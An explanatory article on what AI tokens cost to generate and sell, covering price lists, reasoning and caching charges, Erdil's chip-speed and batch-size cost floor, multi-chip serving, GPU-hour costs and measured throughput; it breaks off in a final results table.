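# What AI tokens cost to generate, and how their price decides which uses of AI pay

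## Tokens, token prices and the meaning of cost

A large language model, such as Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT or Google's Gemini, reads and writes text in small units called tokens. Most companies that sell businesses access to these models charge a rate per million tokens, so the bill for a piece of work is roughly the number of tokens it takes times the rate. Producing tokens also costs money, because whoever runs the model has to buy or rent chips and pay for power. Running a trained model to produce output is called inference, and it is separate from training, the earlier process that creates the model. The cost of producing a token is different from the price a customer pays for it, and people who disagree about whether AI is cheap often have different figures in mind.

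### What a token is

Before a model can read a text, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into pieces called tokens. A common English word is usually one token, and a rare word is usually several. Anthropic's *Pricing* gives a rule of thumb of about 4 characters or 0.75 English words per token, so a million tokens is about 750,000 words. An average web page is about 2,500 tokens, and a research paper in PDF form can reach 125,000.

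The rule varies with the language, the kind of text and the model. According to *Claude Fable 5.1 pricing*, a blog post by the software vendor eesel AI, the tokenizer that Anthropic introduced with Claude Opus 4.7 turns the same text into roughly 30% more tokens than the older one did. A rate of $4 per million tokens on the new tokenizer is equivalent to about $5.20 on the old one. Comparing two models by their rates alone is a common error. It is safer to run a sample of one's own text through both and count the tokens.

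### From prompt to answer

Suppose a customer sends a model a 2,000-token document and asks for a summary. The work happens in two phases.

In the first stage, prefill, the model processes all 2,000 tokens of the prompt together, though servers sometimes split a very long prompt into chunks. For each token, the model computes intermediate numbers, called keys and values, that it reuses for every later token. The server stores these in memory in the key-value cache.

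In the next stage, called decode, the model produces the first token of the answer, adds it to the text, and runs again to produce the next, looking up the stored keys and values instead of recomputing them. An answer of 400 tokens takes about 400 passes, one after another. Some techniques reduce the number of passes. In speculative decoding, for example, a process that needs less computation drafts several tokens and the large model checks them together. But decoding is still basically sequential, which is why output costs more than input.

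The cost of a single token also depends on, among other factors, the length of the text so far, how many other requests the chips are serving at that moment, and whether the needed keys and values are already in memory (Wu and Deng, 2026, *Computational Challenges in Token Economics*). A seller charges one rate across all these conditions.

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. The customer often never sees these reasoning tokens, but the model generates them by the same decode process as the visible answer, with one pass per token, and each uses the same chip time. So sellers bill them as output. Google Cloud's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Agent Platform* has a single output rate for "response and reasoning", and Google labels the output price on its developer list "including thinking tokens". The data returned with each response includes the number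 of reasoning tokens billed.

Reasoning can account for most of the cost of using a model. In *Gemini 3.5 Flash*, the programmer Simon Willison describes asking that model to draw a pelican on a bicycle. His request was 11 tokens long. The reply, including reasoning and drawing code, was 14,403 tokens long and cost just under 13 cents. Willison also reports that running a set of tests on Claude Opus 4.7 cost $5,117 with reasoning at maximum effort and $1,217 with reasoning off. The price per token was the same in both runs. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Rate Card* states that more reasoning effort does not change a model's token price but can change the number of tokens used, and therefore the total cost.

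Caching, by contrast, lowers the price of some input tokens. A model keeps no memory between requests, so a chat program resends the whole conversation at every turn. If the server has kept the keys and values from the previous turn, it can load them and skip prefill for that text. Some sellers charge extra for storage. Anthropic charges 1.25 times the input rate for text it keeps for five minutes and twice the rate for text it keeps for an hour. Storage pays for itself after one reuse at the five-minute rate and after two at the one-hour rate.

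### Reading a price list

The rates below are standard list prices in US dollars per million tokens as of early December 2026. The GPT rates come from OpenAI's *Flagship models* and its rate card, the Claude rates from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* and its general price list, the Gemini rates from Google Cloud, and the Kimi K3 rates from Kimi (2026), the product site of the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

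| Model | Seller | Input | Cached input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | $8.00 | $0.20 | $40.00 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | $8.00 | $0.40 | $40.00 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | $4.00 | $0.20 | $20.00 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | $4.00 | $0.20 | $20.00 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | $3.00 | $0.30 | $15.00 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol and GPT-6.1 Sol | OpenAI | $2.00 | $0.10 | $10.00 |
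| GPT-6 Luna | OpenAI | $0.10 | $0.01 | $0.50 |

Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra are their companies' newest flagships, and Luna is a small model for simple work in bulk. The highest rates for input and output are each 80 times the lowest.

In every row, output costs five times as much as input, but the cached rate varies as a share of the input rate. It is 2.5% for Fable 5.2, 5% for most of the others, and 10% for Kimi K3 and Luna. Kimi K3 is cheaper than Opus 5.5 for fresh input and output, but its cached input costs 50% more. If both models used the same number of tokens, Opus 5.5 would therefore be cheaper for jobs where the model rereads well over 50 cached tokens for each one it writes.

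Some jobs do look like that. An agent, a model that works through a task in many steps, rereads its own history at each step. Woolf (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*, puts cache reads at 96% to 99% of the "total token expenditure" of coding agents. That is believable as a share of the tokens. For it to be a share of the money, an agent would have to read about 2,400 cached tokens for every token it wrote, at Opus 5.5's rates.

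Several things can move the actual rate away from the one in the table:

- Waiting and hurrying. Anthropic takes 50% off for work that it may process later in a batch. Faster service costs double at both Anthropic and OpenAI, and OpenAI's Ultrafast mode for the GPT-6.2 models costs three times the standard rate until the end of February 2027 and six times after that.
- Long prompts. Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 5.5* has a rate of $0.10 for input and $0.50 for output, but only for prompts of up to 100,000 tokens. Above that length both rates are five times higher. Opus 5.5 has no such step.
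- Promotions. Until November 30, 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon cost half of what the table shows. Anthropic states in Anthropic's *Claude Model Pricing* (2026) that a promotional price is not a list price, and a budget that has to last should start from the list.
- Extras. OpenAI and Anthropic both charge $10 per thousand web searches, on top of the tokens in the search results. Keeping the processing in the United States adds 10% on recent Claude models.

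### A short chat, priced by hand

The formula on OpenAI's rate card works for any seller. The total charge is the number of tokens of each kind times the rate for that kind, added up and divided by a million. If a seller charges for storing text in the cache, the stored tokens count as another kind.

Take a chat with Claude Opus 5.5. A user pastes in a 1,500-word report with a request to summarise it, about 2,000 tokens in all. The model reasons for 1,000 tokens and writes a 300-word summary, about 400 tokens. The user then asks a follow-up question of 100 tokens. The model reasons for another 600 and answers in 200. The chat program stores the first prompt in the five-minute cache, and resends the earlier answer but not the earlier reasoning. (The token counts are invented, but ordinary.)

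| Item | Tokens | Rate per million | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| First prompt, with storage | 2,000 | $5.00 | $0.0100 |
| First reply, reasoning | 1,000 | $20.00 | $0.0200 |
| First reply, visible answer | 400 | $20.00 | $0.0080 |
| First prompt again, from the cache | 2,000 | $0.20 | $0.0004 |
| Earlier answer and new question | 500 | $4.00 | $0.0020 |
| Second reply, reasoning | 600 | $20.00 | $0.0120 |
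| Second reply, visible answer | 200 | $20.00 | $0.0040 |
| Total | 6,700 | | $0.0564 |

The chat costs between five and six cents, 57% of which is for reasoning. Counting only the text on the screen, each piece once, would give about two cents, which is too low by a factor of nearly three. Caching saves only about half a cent because the prompt is short and the model reuses it just once.

With the same token counts, the chat would cost 2.8 cents on GPT-6.2 Sol, 11 cents on GPT-6.2 Astra and about a seventh of a cent on GPT-6 Luna. In practice the counts would differ, because models vary in how long they reason and how they split text into tokens.

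Anthropic gives a larger example, an hour of coding with the older Claude Opus 5. The session uses 50,000 input tokens and 15,000 output tokens and costs $0.705, including $0.08 for running time. If 40,000 of the input tokens are read from the cache, the total falls to $0.525. This second figure is slightly too low because it excludes the charge for writing the text to the cache.

### Four meanings of cost

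So far, "cost" has mostly meant what the customer pays, but it can also mean three other amounts. Kimi K3 is a good model for telling them apart because it is open-weight. Anyone can download its parameters, the numbers that training produced, so any company with enough chips can sell access to it. *Kimi K3 Reveals How a Giant Frontier AI Model Works* reported that Moonshot AI offered the model through its own service first and promised to publish the parameters by July 27, 2026. By November, Wickham (2026) listed 21 sellers in *How much do tokens really cost?*

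The price to the customer is the easiest amount to observe. To compare the sellers, Wickham, who works at the software company Posit, combines each one's three rates into a blended price per million tokens. The blend uses a mix that Wickham considers typical of coding agents: 20 input tokens for every output token, with 95% of the input from the cache. Out of every 21 tokens, 19 are cached input, one is fresh input and one is output. At Moonshot's own rates, that gives (19 × $0.30 + $3 + $15) / 21, or $1.13 per million. Five other sellers charge the same, and the full range runs from $0.59 to $1.81 for nominally the same model.

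Marginal cost is the extra cost of producing one more token. Wickham estimates that serving Kimi K3 from an eight-chip machine would cost about $23,000 a month for the machine, its housing and its power. If each chip handles 6,000 tokens per second and the machine does paid work 75% of the time, that comes to $0.25 per million tokens. Wickham calls the analysis crude and did much of it with Claude's help. Comparing this figure with $1.13 also assumes that the 6,000 tokens include input, both cached and uncached. If they don't, the gap would be larger or smaller.

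Even if the $0.25 is right, it is the marginal cost only when a company has to rent more machines in proportion to its sales. If a machine is running and has room to spare, one more token adds at most some electricity, and Wickham's whole power bill of about $700 a month works out at less than one cent per million tokens. If the machine is full, serving one customer means turning another away, and the cost is what that other customer would have paid, perhaps the full $1.13. A figure for the marginal cost of a token is therefore incomplete unless the writer specifies which of these situations it applies to.

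Average cost including training adds a share of the cost of creating the model. Wickham excludes this cost from the $0.25 and estimates it at perhaps several hundred million dollars, which Moonshot's investors have paid. The share per token depends almost entirely on how many tokens the model produces. For example, a training bill of $300 million adds $3 per million tokens if the company sells 100 trillion tokens before it retires the model, and $0.30 if it sells ten times as many. Moonshot's price of $1.13 per million would be far below average cost in the first case and comfortably above it in the second. This is why one person can correctly call tokens subsidised while another correctly calls them profitable.

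The cost that matters to a buyer is that of the finished task, which a price list doesn't show. Wickham shows a conversation with Kimi K3 that held 34,000 tokens and had cost $0.94. Even if all of those had been output tokens, at $15 per million, they would have cost only $0.51. The rest presumably paid for processing the conversation again at each step and for reasoning that the count leaves out. At the blended price, $0.94 buys about 830,000 tokens, about 24 times as many as the conversation held. If the result is unusable, another attempt adds to the cost of the task.

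A use of AI that pays only when tokens are sold below the cost of serving them may stop paying, because that price lasts only as long as someone is willing to cover the loss. When the price is far above that cost, it has room to fall, so a use that is too expensive today may pay later. Prices can fall fast. According to Woolf, OpenAI cut the price of its small GPT-5.6 Luna model by 80% in July 2026.

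## Calculating the lowest possible cost from chip speed and batch size

Wickham estimated a cost of $0.25 per million tokens for Kimi K3 by assuming that each chip handles 6,000 tokens per second. An outsider can check whether that speed is plausible, because manufacturers publish the maximum rates at which a chip can read its memory and do arithmetic. Those rates, the size of the model and the rent of the chip determine the lowest cost any seller can reach with ordinary decoding on that hardware. Erdil (2025) calculated this minimum in *Inference Economics of Language Models*, then added the main factors that raise it.

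### Reading time and arithmetic time

Erdil starts with the simplest case, a single chip running a dense model (one that uses all its parameters for every token) on short prompts. Each decoding step produces one new token for every request in the batch and involves two kinds of work.

The chip has to read all the parameters from its memory. If the model has N parameters of p bytes each, and the chip reads B bytes per second, this takes pN/B seconds. One reading serves the whole batch, so the reading takes as long for one user as for a hundred.

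The chip also has to do the arithmetic. Each parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition per token, so generating one token for each of b requests takes 2Nb operations. A chip that does C operations per second needs 2Nb/C seconds for this, so the time grows in proportion to the batch size.

A chip can read the next parameters while it calculates with the last ones. The step therefore takes as long as the slower job:

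time per step = max( pN / B , 2Nb / C )

Each step yields b tokens. Dividing by b gives the chip time per token, in GPU-seconds (one AI chip, or GPU, for one second):

GPU-seconds per token = max( pN / (bB) , 2N / C )

While reading is the slower job, each extra request makes every token cheaper and slows nobody down. Once arithmetic is the slower job, extra requests make everyone wait longer and save nothing. The break-even batch size, b*, is where the two times are equal:

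b* = pC / 2B

N cancels out, so the break-even batch for a dense model depends on the chip and the number format, not on the model's size. Erdil advises operators to fill the batch up to b* and send any further requests to another copy of the model.

### An 8-billion-parameter model on one chip

The H100, an Nvidia data-centre chip, reads 3.35 trillion bytes per second, according to *Separating Intelligence from Inference* (2026). It can perform up to 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, according to zeux's *LLM inference speed of light* (2024), and half as many on 16-bit numbers. Suppose it rents for $2 an hour, the figure Erdil uses, and runs a model with 8 billion parameters of 16 bits (2 bytes) each.

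Reading the 16 billion bytes of parameters takes 4.8 milliseconds, while the arithmetic for one token takes 16 microseconds. With a single user, the chip's arithmetic units are therefore idle more than 99% of the time. At the break-even batch size, about 295, the arithmetic takes as long as reading the parameters.

| Batch size | Time per step | Tokens per second, each user | Tokens per second, all users | Cost per million output tokens |
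|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.8 ms | 209 | 209 | $2.65 |
| 8 | 4.8 ms | 209 | 1,675 | $0.33 |
| 32 | 4.8 ms | 209 | 6,700 | $0.083 |
| 128 | 4.8 ms | 209 | 26,800 | $0.021 |
| 295 | 4.8 ms | 209 | 61,800 | $0.009 |
| 590 | 9.5 ms | 105 | 61,800 | $0.009 |

The same model on the same chip costs $2.65 or less than a cent, depending only on how many people are using it at once. An H100 is a poor buy for one user. *Separating Intelligence from Inference* estimates that a larger model, with 70 billion parameters compressed to 38 GB, would generate 10 to 11 tokens per second on an Apple M4 Max and about 90 on an H100, which costs twenty times as much. The H100 is worth its price only when it serves many requests each time it reads the parameters.

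To repeat the calculation for another dense model:

1. Find N, and set p to 2 bytes for 16-bit parameters, 1 for 8-bit or 0.5 for 4-bit.
2. Find B and C for the chip, taking C at the precision the chip will calculate in.
3. Work out pN/(bB) and 2N/C, and keep the larger.
4. Multiply by the hourly rent, divide by 3,600, and multiply by a million.

The easiest mistake is to use the wrong C. Using the 8-bit figure for a 16-bit model makes the lowest possible cost look half as high as it is, and chip makers often advertise a higher "sparse" figure that chips can't reach with ordinary models. Another mistake is to quote the cost at a batch size of one as the cost of running a model. In this example, that figure would be almost 300 times too high for a busy server.

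The floor assumes that chips reach their advertised speeds. Erdil assumes that a chip sustains at most 75% of its advertised reading speed and 70% of its advertised arithmetic speed, which would raise the ends of the table to $3.54 and 1.3 cents. The floor also omits idle hours, staff, the cost of creating the model, and the overhead of batching. In the formula, increasing the batch from 8 requests to 48 cuts the cost by a factor of 6, but *Beyond Per-Token Pricing* (2026) cites a test on Nvidia A800 chips in which the cost fell by a factor of 2.6.

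### Long contexts and the key-value cache

The biggest omission for most real uses is the key-value cache. At every step the chip has to read the stored keys and values of the whole text so far. Each user has a different text, so batching spreads the reading of the parameters over more users but doesn't reduce the cache reading per user. If each token of text takes k bytes of cache and each request holds L tokens, the reading time per step becomes (pN + bLk)/B.

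The size of k is the number of layers in the model, times the number of key and value heads per layer, times the count of numbers stored per head, times p. A typical 8-billion-parameter model has 32 layers, with 8 key heads and 8 value heads per layer and 128 numbers per head, so k is about 131,000 bytes at 16 bits.

With 295 users who each have 1,000 tokens of text, the cache comes to 39 GB, more than twice the size of the parameters, and the cost per million output tokens rises from 0.9 cents to 3.1 cents. A bigger batch would lower the cost slightly, but not below 2.2 cents, the cost of reading the cache alone. Once a text is longer than about 410 tokens, reading its cache takes longer than the arithmetic for its next token, so no batch size reaches the 0.9-cent floor. The H100's 80 GB of memory also limits text length, to about 1,650 tokens per user at a batch size of 295 once the parameters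 are loaded.

Erdil's example is Mistral Large 2, a dense model with 123 billion parameters and about 360 KB of cache per token. At 100,000 tokens of context, each new token requires reading 36 GB of cache, and these reads alone cost $6.06 per million output tokens. In batches larger than seven, the chips spend more time reading caches than parameters.

Model designers have found ways to reduce this term. In grouped-query attention, several of the heads that search the text share one set of keys and values. Erdil calculates that without such sharing, a chip working on very long texts would use less than 1% of its arithmetic capacity. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model, stores a compressed version of the keys and values, about 60 KB per token, and recovers what it needs with extra arithmetic. For long texts, that should make it about six times cheaper to serve than Mistral Large 2.

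### Mixture-of-experts models

Many large models today use a mixture-of-experts design instead of a dense one. Most of their parameters sit in separate blocks called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. The arithmetic per token depends only on the active parameters, the ones that token uses, so the floor becomes 2N(active)/C.

The reading time doesn't fall in the same way, because different tokens in a batch use different experts. If each token uses one expert in eight at random, a batch of 16 tokens uses 88% of the experts on average. For a large batch, the chip has to read nearly the whole model, which multiplies the break-even batch size by the ratio of total to active parameters.

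Reiner Pope, who runs the chip company MatX and used to work on Google's AI chips, puts the break-even batch size at about 300 times a model's sparsity in the Dwarkesh Podcast lecture *The math behind how LLMs are trained and served*. Pope takes the sparsity of DeepSeek's model as 8, which gives a batch of two to three thousand. But Pope also says the model has 37 billion active parameters out of about 700 billion, a ratio of 19, which gives a break-even batch of about 5,700 by the lecture's equation. A dense model needs a batch of only about 300.

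Users mostly don't have to wait for a batch of 2,000 to fill up. Pope compares the server to a station where a train leaves every 20 milliseconds, full or not. A request that just misses one batch joins the next and gets its token within about 40 milliseconds. But a seller does need enough traffic to fill batches of this size. Pope estimates that this means about 128,000 tokens per second, roughly a thousandth of what Google had announced for all of Gemini.

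For these models, practical costs can be far above the floor. At 8 bits on H100s, the arithmetic floor for DeepSeek-V3 is about 2 cents per million tokens. In Erdil's fuller model, a sensible set-up costs $1.10 per million tokens, using 54 chips and a batch of 247 to give each user 116 tokens per second. The batch is far below break-even because Erdil assumes customers will pay a lot for speed.

### Smaller numbers and fewer readings

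Storing each parameter in 8 bits instead of 16 halves the reading time. If the chip also calculates in 8 bits, an H100's arithmetic speed doubles. In the worked example, the cost at a batch size of one then halves to about $1.33, the lowest possible cost halves to about 0.45 cents, and the break-even batch stays at 295. If the chip still calculates in 16 bits, the lowest possible cost doesn't change, but a batch half as large is enough to reach it.

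Erdil's fuller model gives nearly the same saving as this simple account. Llama 3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, costs $0.70 per million tokens on 13 chips with 16-bit parameters, $0.37 on 7 chips with 8-bit parameters and $0.23 on 4 chips with 4-bit parameters. It also runs faster with each reduction in precision. But the formula leaves out quality, and less precise parameters can make a model's answers worse.

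Speculative decoding is another way to read the parameters fewer times per token. A small model guesses several tokens and the large model checks them in one pass, so reading the large model's parameters once can yield more than one token. By Erdil's formula, if the small model proposes four tokens and each has an 80% chance of acceptance, a pass yields about three tokens on average. Erdil finds that speculative decoding raises the speed of Llama 3 70B by 66% at the same cost per token, and doubles the speed of the larger Llama 3.1 405B.

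*Set Block Decoding is a Language Model Inference Accelerator* (2025) describes a method in which the model itself fills in a block of tokens at once, and needs three to five times fewer passes. In a theoretical timing for an 8-billion-parameter model on an H100, a block of 16 tokens slowed each pass by only a few percent for batches of up to 16 requests. Sixteen requests of 16 tokens each come to 256 tokens, which is below the break-even point of 295, so the chip can do the extra arithmetic in time it would otherwise spend waiting for its memory. A full batch leaves no spare time, so guessing ahead would save much less or even cost more. These methods therefore mostly help servers that run below break-even.

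### Several chips, and the price of speed

Big models don't fit on one chip, and even small ones run faster on several. Each chip holds a slice of every layer, so it has less to read and calculate. But the chips have to combine their partial results several times per layer before any can continue, and this exchange takes time however small the messages are.

Erdil counts four exchanges per layer and, in a simplified version, has each take about 2 microseconds times (√G − 1), where G is the number of chips. The formula becomes:

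time per step = layers × 4 × 2 µs × (√G − 1) + max( pN / (GB) , 2Nb / (GC) )

For the 8-billion-parameter model with 32 layers and a full batch of 295, that works out as follows.

| Chips | Time per step | Tokens per second, each user | Cost per million output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.78 ms | 209 | 0.90 cents |
| 2 | 2.49 ms | 401 | 0.94 cents |
| 4 | 1.45 ms | 690 | 1.09 cents |
| 8 | 1.07 ms | 939 | 1.60 cents |
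| 11 | 1.03 ms | 973 | 2.13 cents |
| 16 | 1.07 ms | 938 | 3.21 cents |

The first few chips add speed at almost no extra cost, but the last few of the 11 add very little. Beyond 11 chips, the model gets slower as well as more expensive, because communication delay grows faster than reading time shrinks. This set-up cannot reach 2,000 tokens per second at any price.

Erdil shows that for large models, the fastest possible serving in this simplified version costs about three times the floor. Serving is fastest when adding a chip would save as much reading time as it adds in delay. Given how the two times depend on G, that happens when the delay is twice as long as the reading time. The chips then work for a third of each step and wait for the rest, so each token takes three times as much chip time. For the small model in the table, the multiple is 2.4.

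Erdil calls the factor of three unrealistic, and it is much too favorable to fast serving. It leaves out the limited capacity of the links between chips. The amount of data the chips exchange grows with the batch, so an operator who wants speed has to cut the batch below break-even and loses some of the saving from shared reading. Erdil's fuller model also adds fixed delays of about 4 microseconds to start each calculation and about 7 to start each exchange. For the 8-billion-parameter model, these delays total 1.4 milliseconds per step, more than the entire fastest step in the table.

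A server can be well run even if it uses little of its chips' arithmetic capacity. Erdil asks at the outset whether it is bad engineering for a company to use only 15% of that capacity when it serves Llama 3 70B at 16 bits on eight H100s and gives each user 70 tokens per second. The setup recommended by Erdil's fuller model for short texts without speculative decoding is almost the same. It gives each user 69 tokens per second on eight chips with a batch of 127, costs $0.52 per million tokens, and also uses about 15% of the chips' arithmetic capacity.

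In the simplified model, the top speed grows only with the cube root of memory bandwidth. Groq, which makes its own inference chips, has up to 80 trillion bytes per second on each, 24 times the H100's figure. In the model, that much bandwidth raises the top speed about 2.9 times. Erdil reports that Groq was in practice two to three times faster than the fastest seller using Nvidia chips.

### How the predictions compared with 2024 prices

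Erdil checked the model against prices and speeds collected in 2024 by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI services. Fireworks, the fastest provider using Nvidia chips, offered Llama 3 8B at about 400 tokens per second for 20 cents per million tokens, and Llama 3 70B at about 150 tokens per second for 90 cents per million. Under the simplified multi-chip model, both speeds were at least half the maximum, and both prices were less than twice the cost of renting the chips.

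That is a good result for such a crude model, but it depends on an assumption about demand. Erdil's curves cap the total number of tokens customers want, which keeps batches small. With full batches, the same equations give a cost of about one cent for Llama 3 8B at that speed, so 20 cents would be a markup of roughly twentyfold. The comparison therefore supports the equations only if the seller had little traffic per copy of Llama, and we can't tell from the price data whether it did.

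Fireworks' offer for Llama 3 70B was better than should be possible under the fuller model, even with 8-bit parameters. Erdil infers that Fireworks must have used speculative decoding or something similar, which would make the offer possible. That is plausible, but selling below cost would also explain the data.

The predicted relation between size and speed was more accurate. Erdil derives a rule of thumb that a dense model's speed is inversely proportional to the square root of its parameter count. Starting from 400 tokens per second for Llama 3 8B, the rule gives 135 for a 70-billion-parameter model and 56 for a 405-billion-parameter model. Both figures were consistent with the speeds that the leading sellers offered. Margins and subsidies can't distort this test because it doesn't involve prices.

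### Why output, cached input and speed have the prices they do

The model processes all the tokens in a prompt together, so the formula treats a 2,000-token prompt as a batch of 2,000, well above break-even. Finn finds in *How fast can an LLM go?* that this stage, called prefill, is limited by arithmetic in every configuration he considers, even with one request at a time. Input therefore costs close to the minimum no matter who sends it. Output costs that little only when enough other people are requesting output at the same time and their texts are short.

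Erdil estimates that a chip uses at least 50% of its arithmetic capacity in prefill and about 17% in decoding, which makes output about three times as expensive as input. That matched OpenAI's prices for GPT-4o in 2024. At practical speeds, Erdil estimates a ratio of three to five, and Pope infers from a price ratio of five that decoding is heavily limited by memory. In today's price lists, the ratio is exactly five, the top of Erdil's range, for large and small models from four companies. Their real cost ratios can hardly all be the same, so although the formula explains why output should cost several times more than input, the exact figure of five looks like a convention.

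Since prefill needs arithmetic and decoding needs memory bandwidth, some operators run them on separate machines. Wu and Deng cite DistServe, a research system built this way. Each phase can then have its own B, C and batch size in the formula.

**Long prompts.** Reading a longer cache makes every output token cost more, but not all price lists reflect this. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* doubles the input price and adds 50% to the output price for prompts above 272,000 tokens. Anthropic charges the same rate per token for a 900,000-token request as for a 9,000-token one on most of its recent models. Real costs rise gradually, so a step in a price list, or the lack of one, is weak evidence about them. Pope still uses one such step to estimate cache size. Gemini 3.1 cost 50% more above 200,000 tokens. If that is where reading the cache starts to take longer than the arithmetic, a model with 100 billion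 active parameters would store just under 2 KB per token. Pope considers that plausible but a little small; Mistral Large 2 stores 360 KB per token.

Fetching the stored keys and values for cached input takes much less time than calculating them again. For the 8-billion-parameter model, calculating them takes 16 microseconds of chip time per token. Fetching one token's 131,000 bytes takes 2.6 microseconds over a link that carries 50 billion bytes per second, the speed Erdil gives for the network between H100 machines, and the chip can do other work meanwhile. A discount of 80% or 90% on cached input is therefore easy to justify on cost.

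The saving should be larger for bigger models, because arithmetic usually grows faster than cache size as models get bigger. Prices fit this pattern loosely. Cached input costs 2.5% of the normal rate on Claude Fable 5.2 and 10% on the small Haiku 5.5, but it also costs 10% on GPT-6 Astra, which is not a small model.

Keeping the cache costs money too, since it takes up memory. Pope suggests storing it in a kind of memory that takes about as long to read in full as the cache has to last. A full read takes about 20 milliseconds for the memory on the chip, perhaps a minute for flash storage and an hour for a spinning disk. On that reasoning, Anthropic's five-minute and one-hour caches may be stored on flash and on disk respectively, though Pope was surprised by the idea that anyone still used disks for this.

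**Fast modes.** Anthropic describes its fast mode as the same model in a configuration that "prioritizes speed over cost efficiency". In the formulas, smaller batches and more chips per copy of the model both increase speed but use more chip time per token. mlechner's *The Economics of LLM Inference* attributes such tiers to batch size and queue priority.

The extra cost of faster generation is harder to estimate. In the simplified model, going from one chip to three makes the 8-billion-parameter model 2.7 times as fast for 12% more money. Anthropic charges twice the standard price for up to 2.5 times the speed. The difference could come from communication limits that the simplified model ignores, smaller batches, or profit margin. The price is a poor guide to the cost because it has changed so much. Willison (2026) recorded a price of six times the standard rate for the same 2.5-fold speed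 when fast mode first appeared in February 2026, after a short promotion at three times the standard rate.

**Slow modes.** According to the formula, making users wait longer than usual saves little. Once a batch has reached break-even, the remaining cost is the arithmetic and cache reading done separately for each user, and a busy server fills its batch within milliseconds. Yet OpenAI takes 30% off for some background requests that can wait up to two hours and 40% off for those that can wait up to eight. The formula has no term that could make an eight-hour wait cheaper than a two-hour one. The saving most likely comes from using hardware that would otherwise be idle at night or between peaks in demand.

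## Estimating the real cost from hardware, throughput and idle time

The floor calculated from chip specifications assumes that a chip reaches its advertised speed and never runs short of customers. To estimate what a seller really pays, use a measured speed and allow for idle time:

cost per million tokens = hourly hardware cost / (tokens per second × 3,600 × utilisation) × 1,000,000

Wickham estimates that Kimi K3 costs $0.25 per million tokens by dividing a chip's hourly cost, about $4, by the number of tokens it generates in an hour at 6,000 tokens per second and 75% utilisation.

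To apply the formula:

1. Decide whose hourly cost you want, an owner's or a renter's.
2. Find a measured throughput for the model, the chip and the speed you want each user to get. Note whether it counts input tokens, and whether it counts cached ones.
3. For utilisation, divide the tokens customers paid for in a month by the tokens the hardware could have processed in that month.
4. Before comparing the result with a price, check that both refer to the same mix of input, cached and output tokens.

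Measured throughput already reflects how much of a chip's arithmetic capacity is used, which Erdil puts at about 15% for one well-run server. Using that 15% as the utilisation in this formula would count the unused capacity twice.

### The cost of a GPU-hour

Epoch AI, a research group, models a data centre with one gigawatt of power for its computing equipment. In the model, a large US cloud company owns the site and fills it with Nvidia's GB200 chips, in racks of 72. *The finances of AI*, by Epoch AI, estimates that such a site costs $38 billion to build and equip and $0.9 billion a year to run.

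Adding these two figures requires turning the purchase price into a yearly cost that covers the loss of value and the return investors expect. Epoch AI uses 24% of the price per year for servers and networking, equal to the yearly payment on a five-year loan at about 6.4% interest. Buildings last longer, so it uses 13% for them. The total is $8.5 billion a year, and servers account for 60% of it.

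Electricity is a small part. Epoch AI assumes a price of 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, an average draw of 71% of capacity, and 14% extra for cooling and other overhead. That makes about $0.59 billion a year, or 7% of the total. (The 71% is a share of electrical power. It would be a mistake to use it as the utilisation in the formula.)

If each chip needs about 2 kilowatts, including its share of the other equipment in the rack, the one-gigawatt site holds 500,000 chips, and a GPU-hour costs $1.94. *DeepSeek R1 — GB200 NVL72 vs H100 Performance per Dollar*, by the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis, gives a figure of $1.86 for a large owner of the same chip. The match is partly luck, since this estimate would fall to $1.75 at 1.8 kilowatts per chip.

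The lifetime of the equipment affects the cost more than the price of power does. Epoch AI calculates that the yearly cost would be about $13 billion ($2.97 per GPU-hour) if servers and networking lasted three years, and $7 billion ($1.60 per GPU-hour) if they lasted seven.

Hardware also costs far more than electricity for the next generation of chips. Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt* reports an electricity bill of $1.3 billion a year, with depreciation six times as high. That electricity bill is more than double Epoch AI's. Depreciation of $7.8 billion a year on a $47 billion site implies a life of six years, and it leaves out any return on the money invested.

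Renting costs more than owning, and recently much more:

| Chip | Kind of figure | Date | Per GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | Large owner's cost | July 2026 | $1.17 |
| H100 | Rent in actual transactions | October 2026 | $2.74 |
| H100 | Advertised rent | October 2026 | $3.53 |
| B300 | Large owner's cost | July 2026 | $2.26 |
| B300 | Retail rate | July 2026 | $3.00 |
| B300 | Implied rent | November 2026 | $10.85 |

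The July figures come from SemiAnalysis, the October figures from EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026), and the November figure from EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026).

I would not rely heavily on the $10.85, because it is a single reading of an "implied" price, and the two October figures for the H100 differ by 29% although they cover the same chip at about the same time. But other data also show rents rising. In *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı, 2026), the median advertised on-demand rate for the newest chips rose from $2.12 in October 2024 to $5.45 in November 2026. That group includes a cheap consumer card, the RTX 5090, so the rate for a B300 alone is probably higher.

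So a company that bought its B300s and one that rents them today can face costs several times apart for the same tokens.

### Measured throughput

SemiAnalysis also runs InferenceX, an open-source benchmark that serves open-weight models on real chips with widely used software. It increases the number of simultaneous users in steps and records two speeds at each step. Throughput is the number of tokens per second that each chip processes for all users combined. What SemiAnalysis calls interactivity is the number of tokens per second that each user receives.

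The newest test in the benchmark is AgentX, which imitates coding agents. To build it, Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (*AgentX*, 2026) recorded 393 sessions of SemiAnalysis staff using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The test replays these sessions with synthetic text of the same length, keeping the original pauses, the bursts of requests from sub-agents, and the pattern of repeated text that determines how much a server can read from its cache. After a warm-up, each measurement lasts an hour. The test measures how fast tokens are generated but not the quality of the answers.

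SemiAnalysis' *Running Kimi K3 on B300* has these results from August 2026, with costs at $2.26 per GPU-hour and full utilisation:

| Tokens per second, each user | Tokens per second, each chip | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 7,855 | $0.08 |
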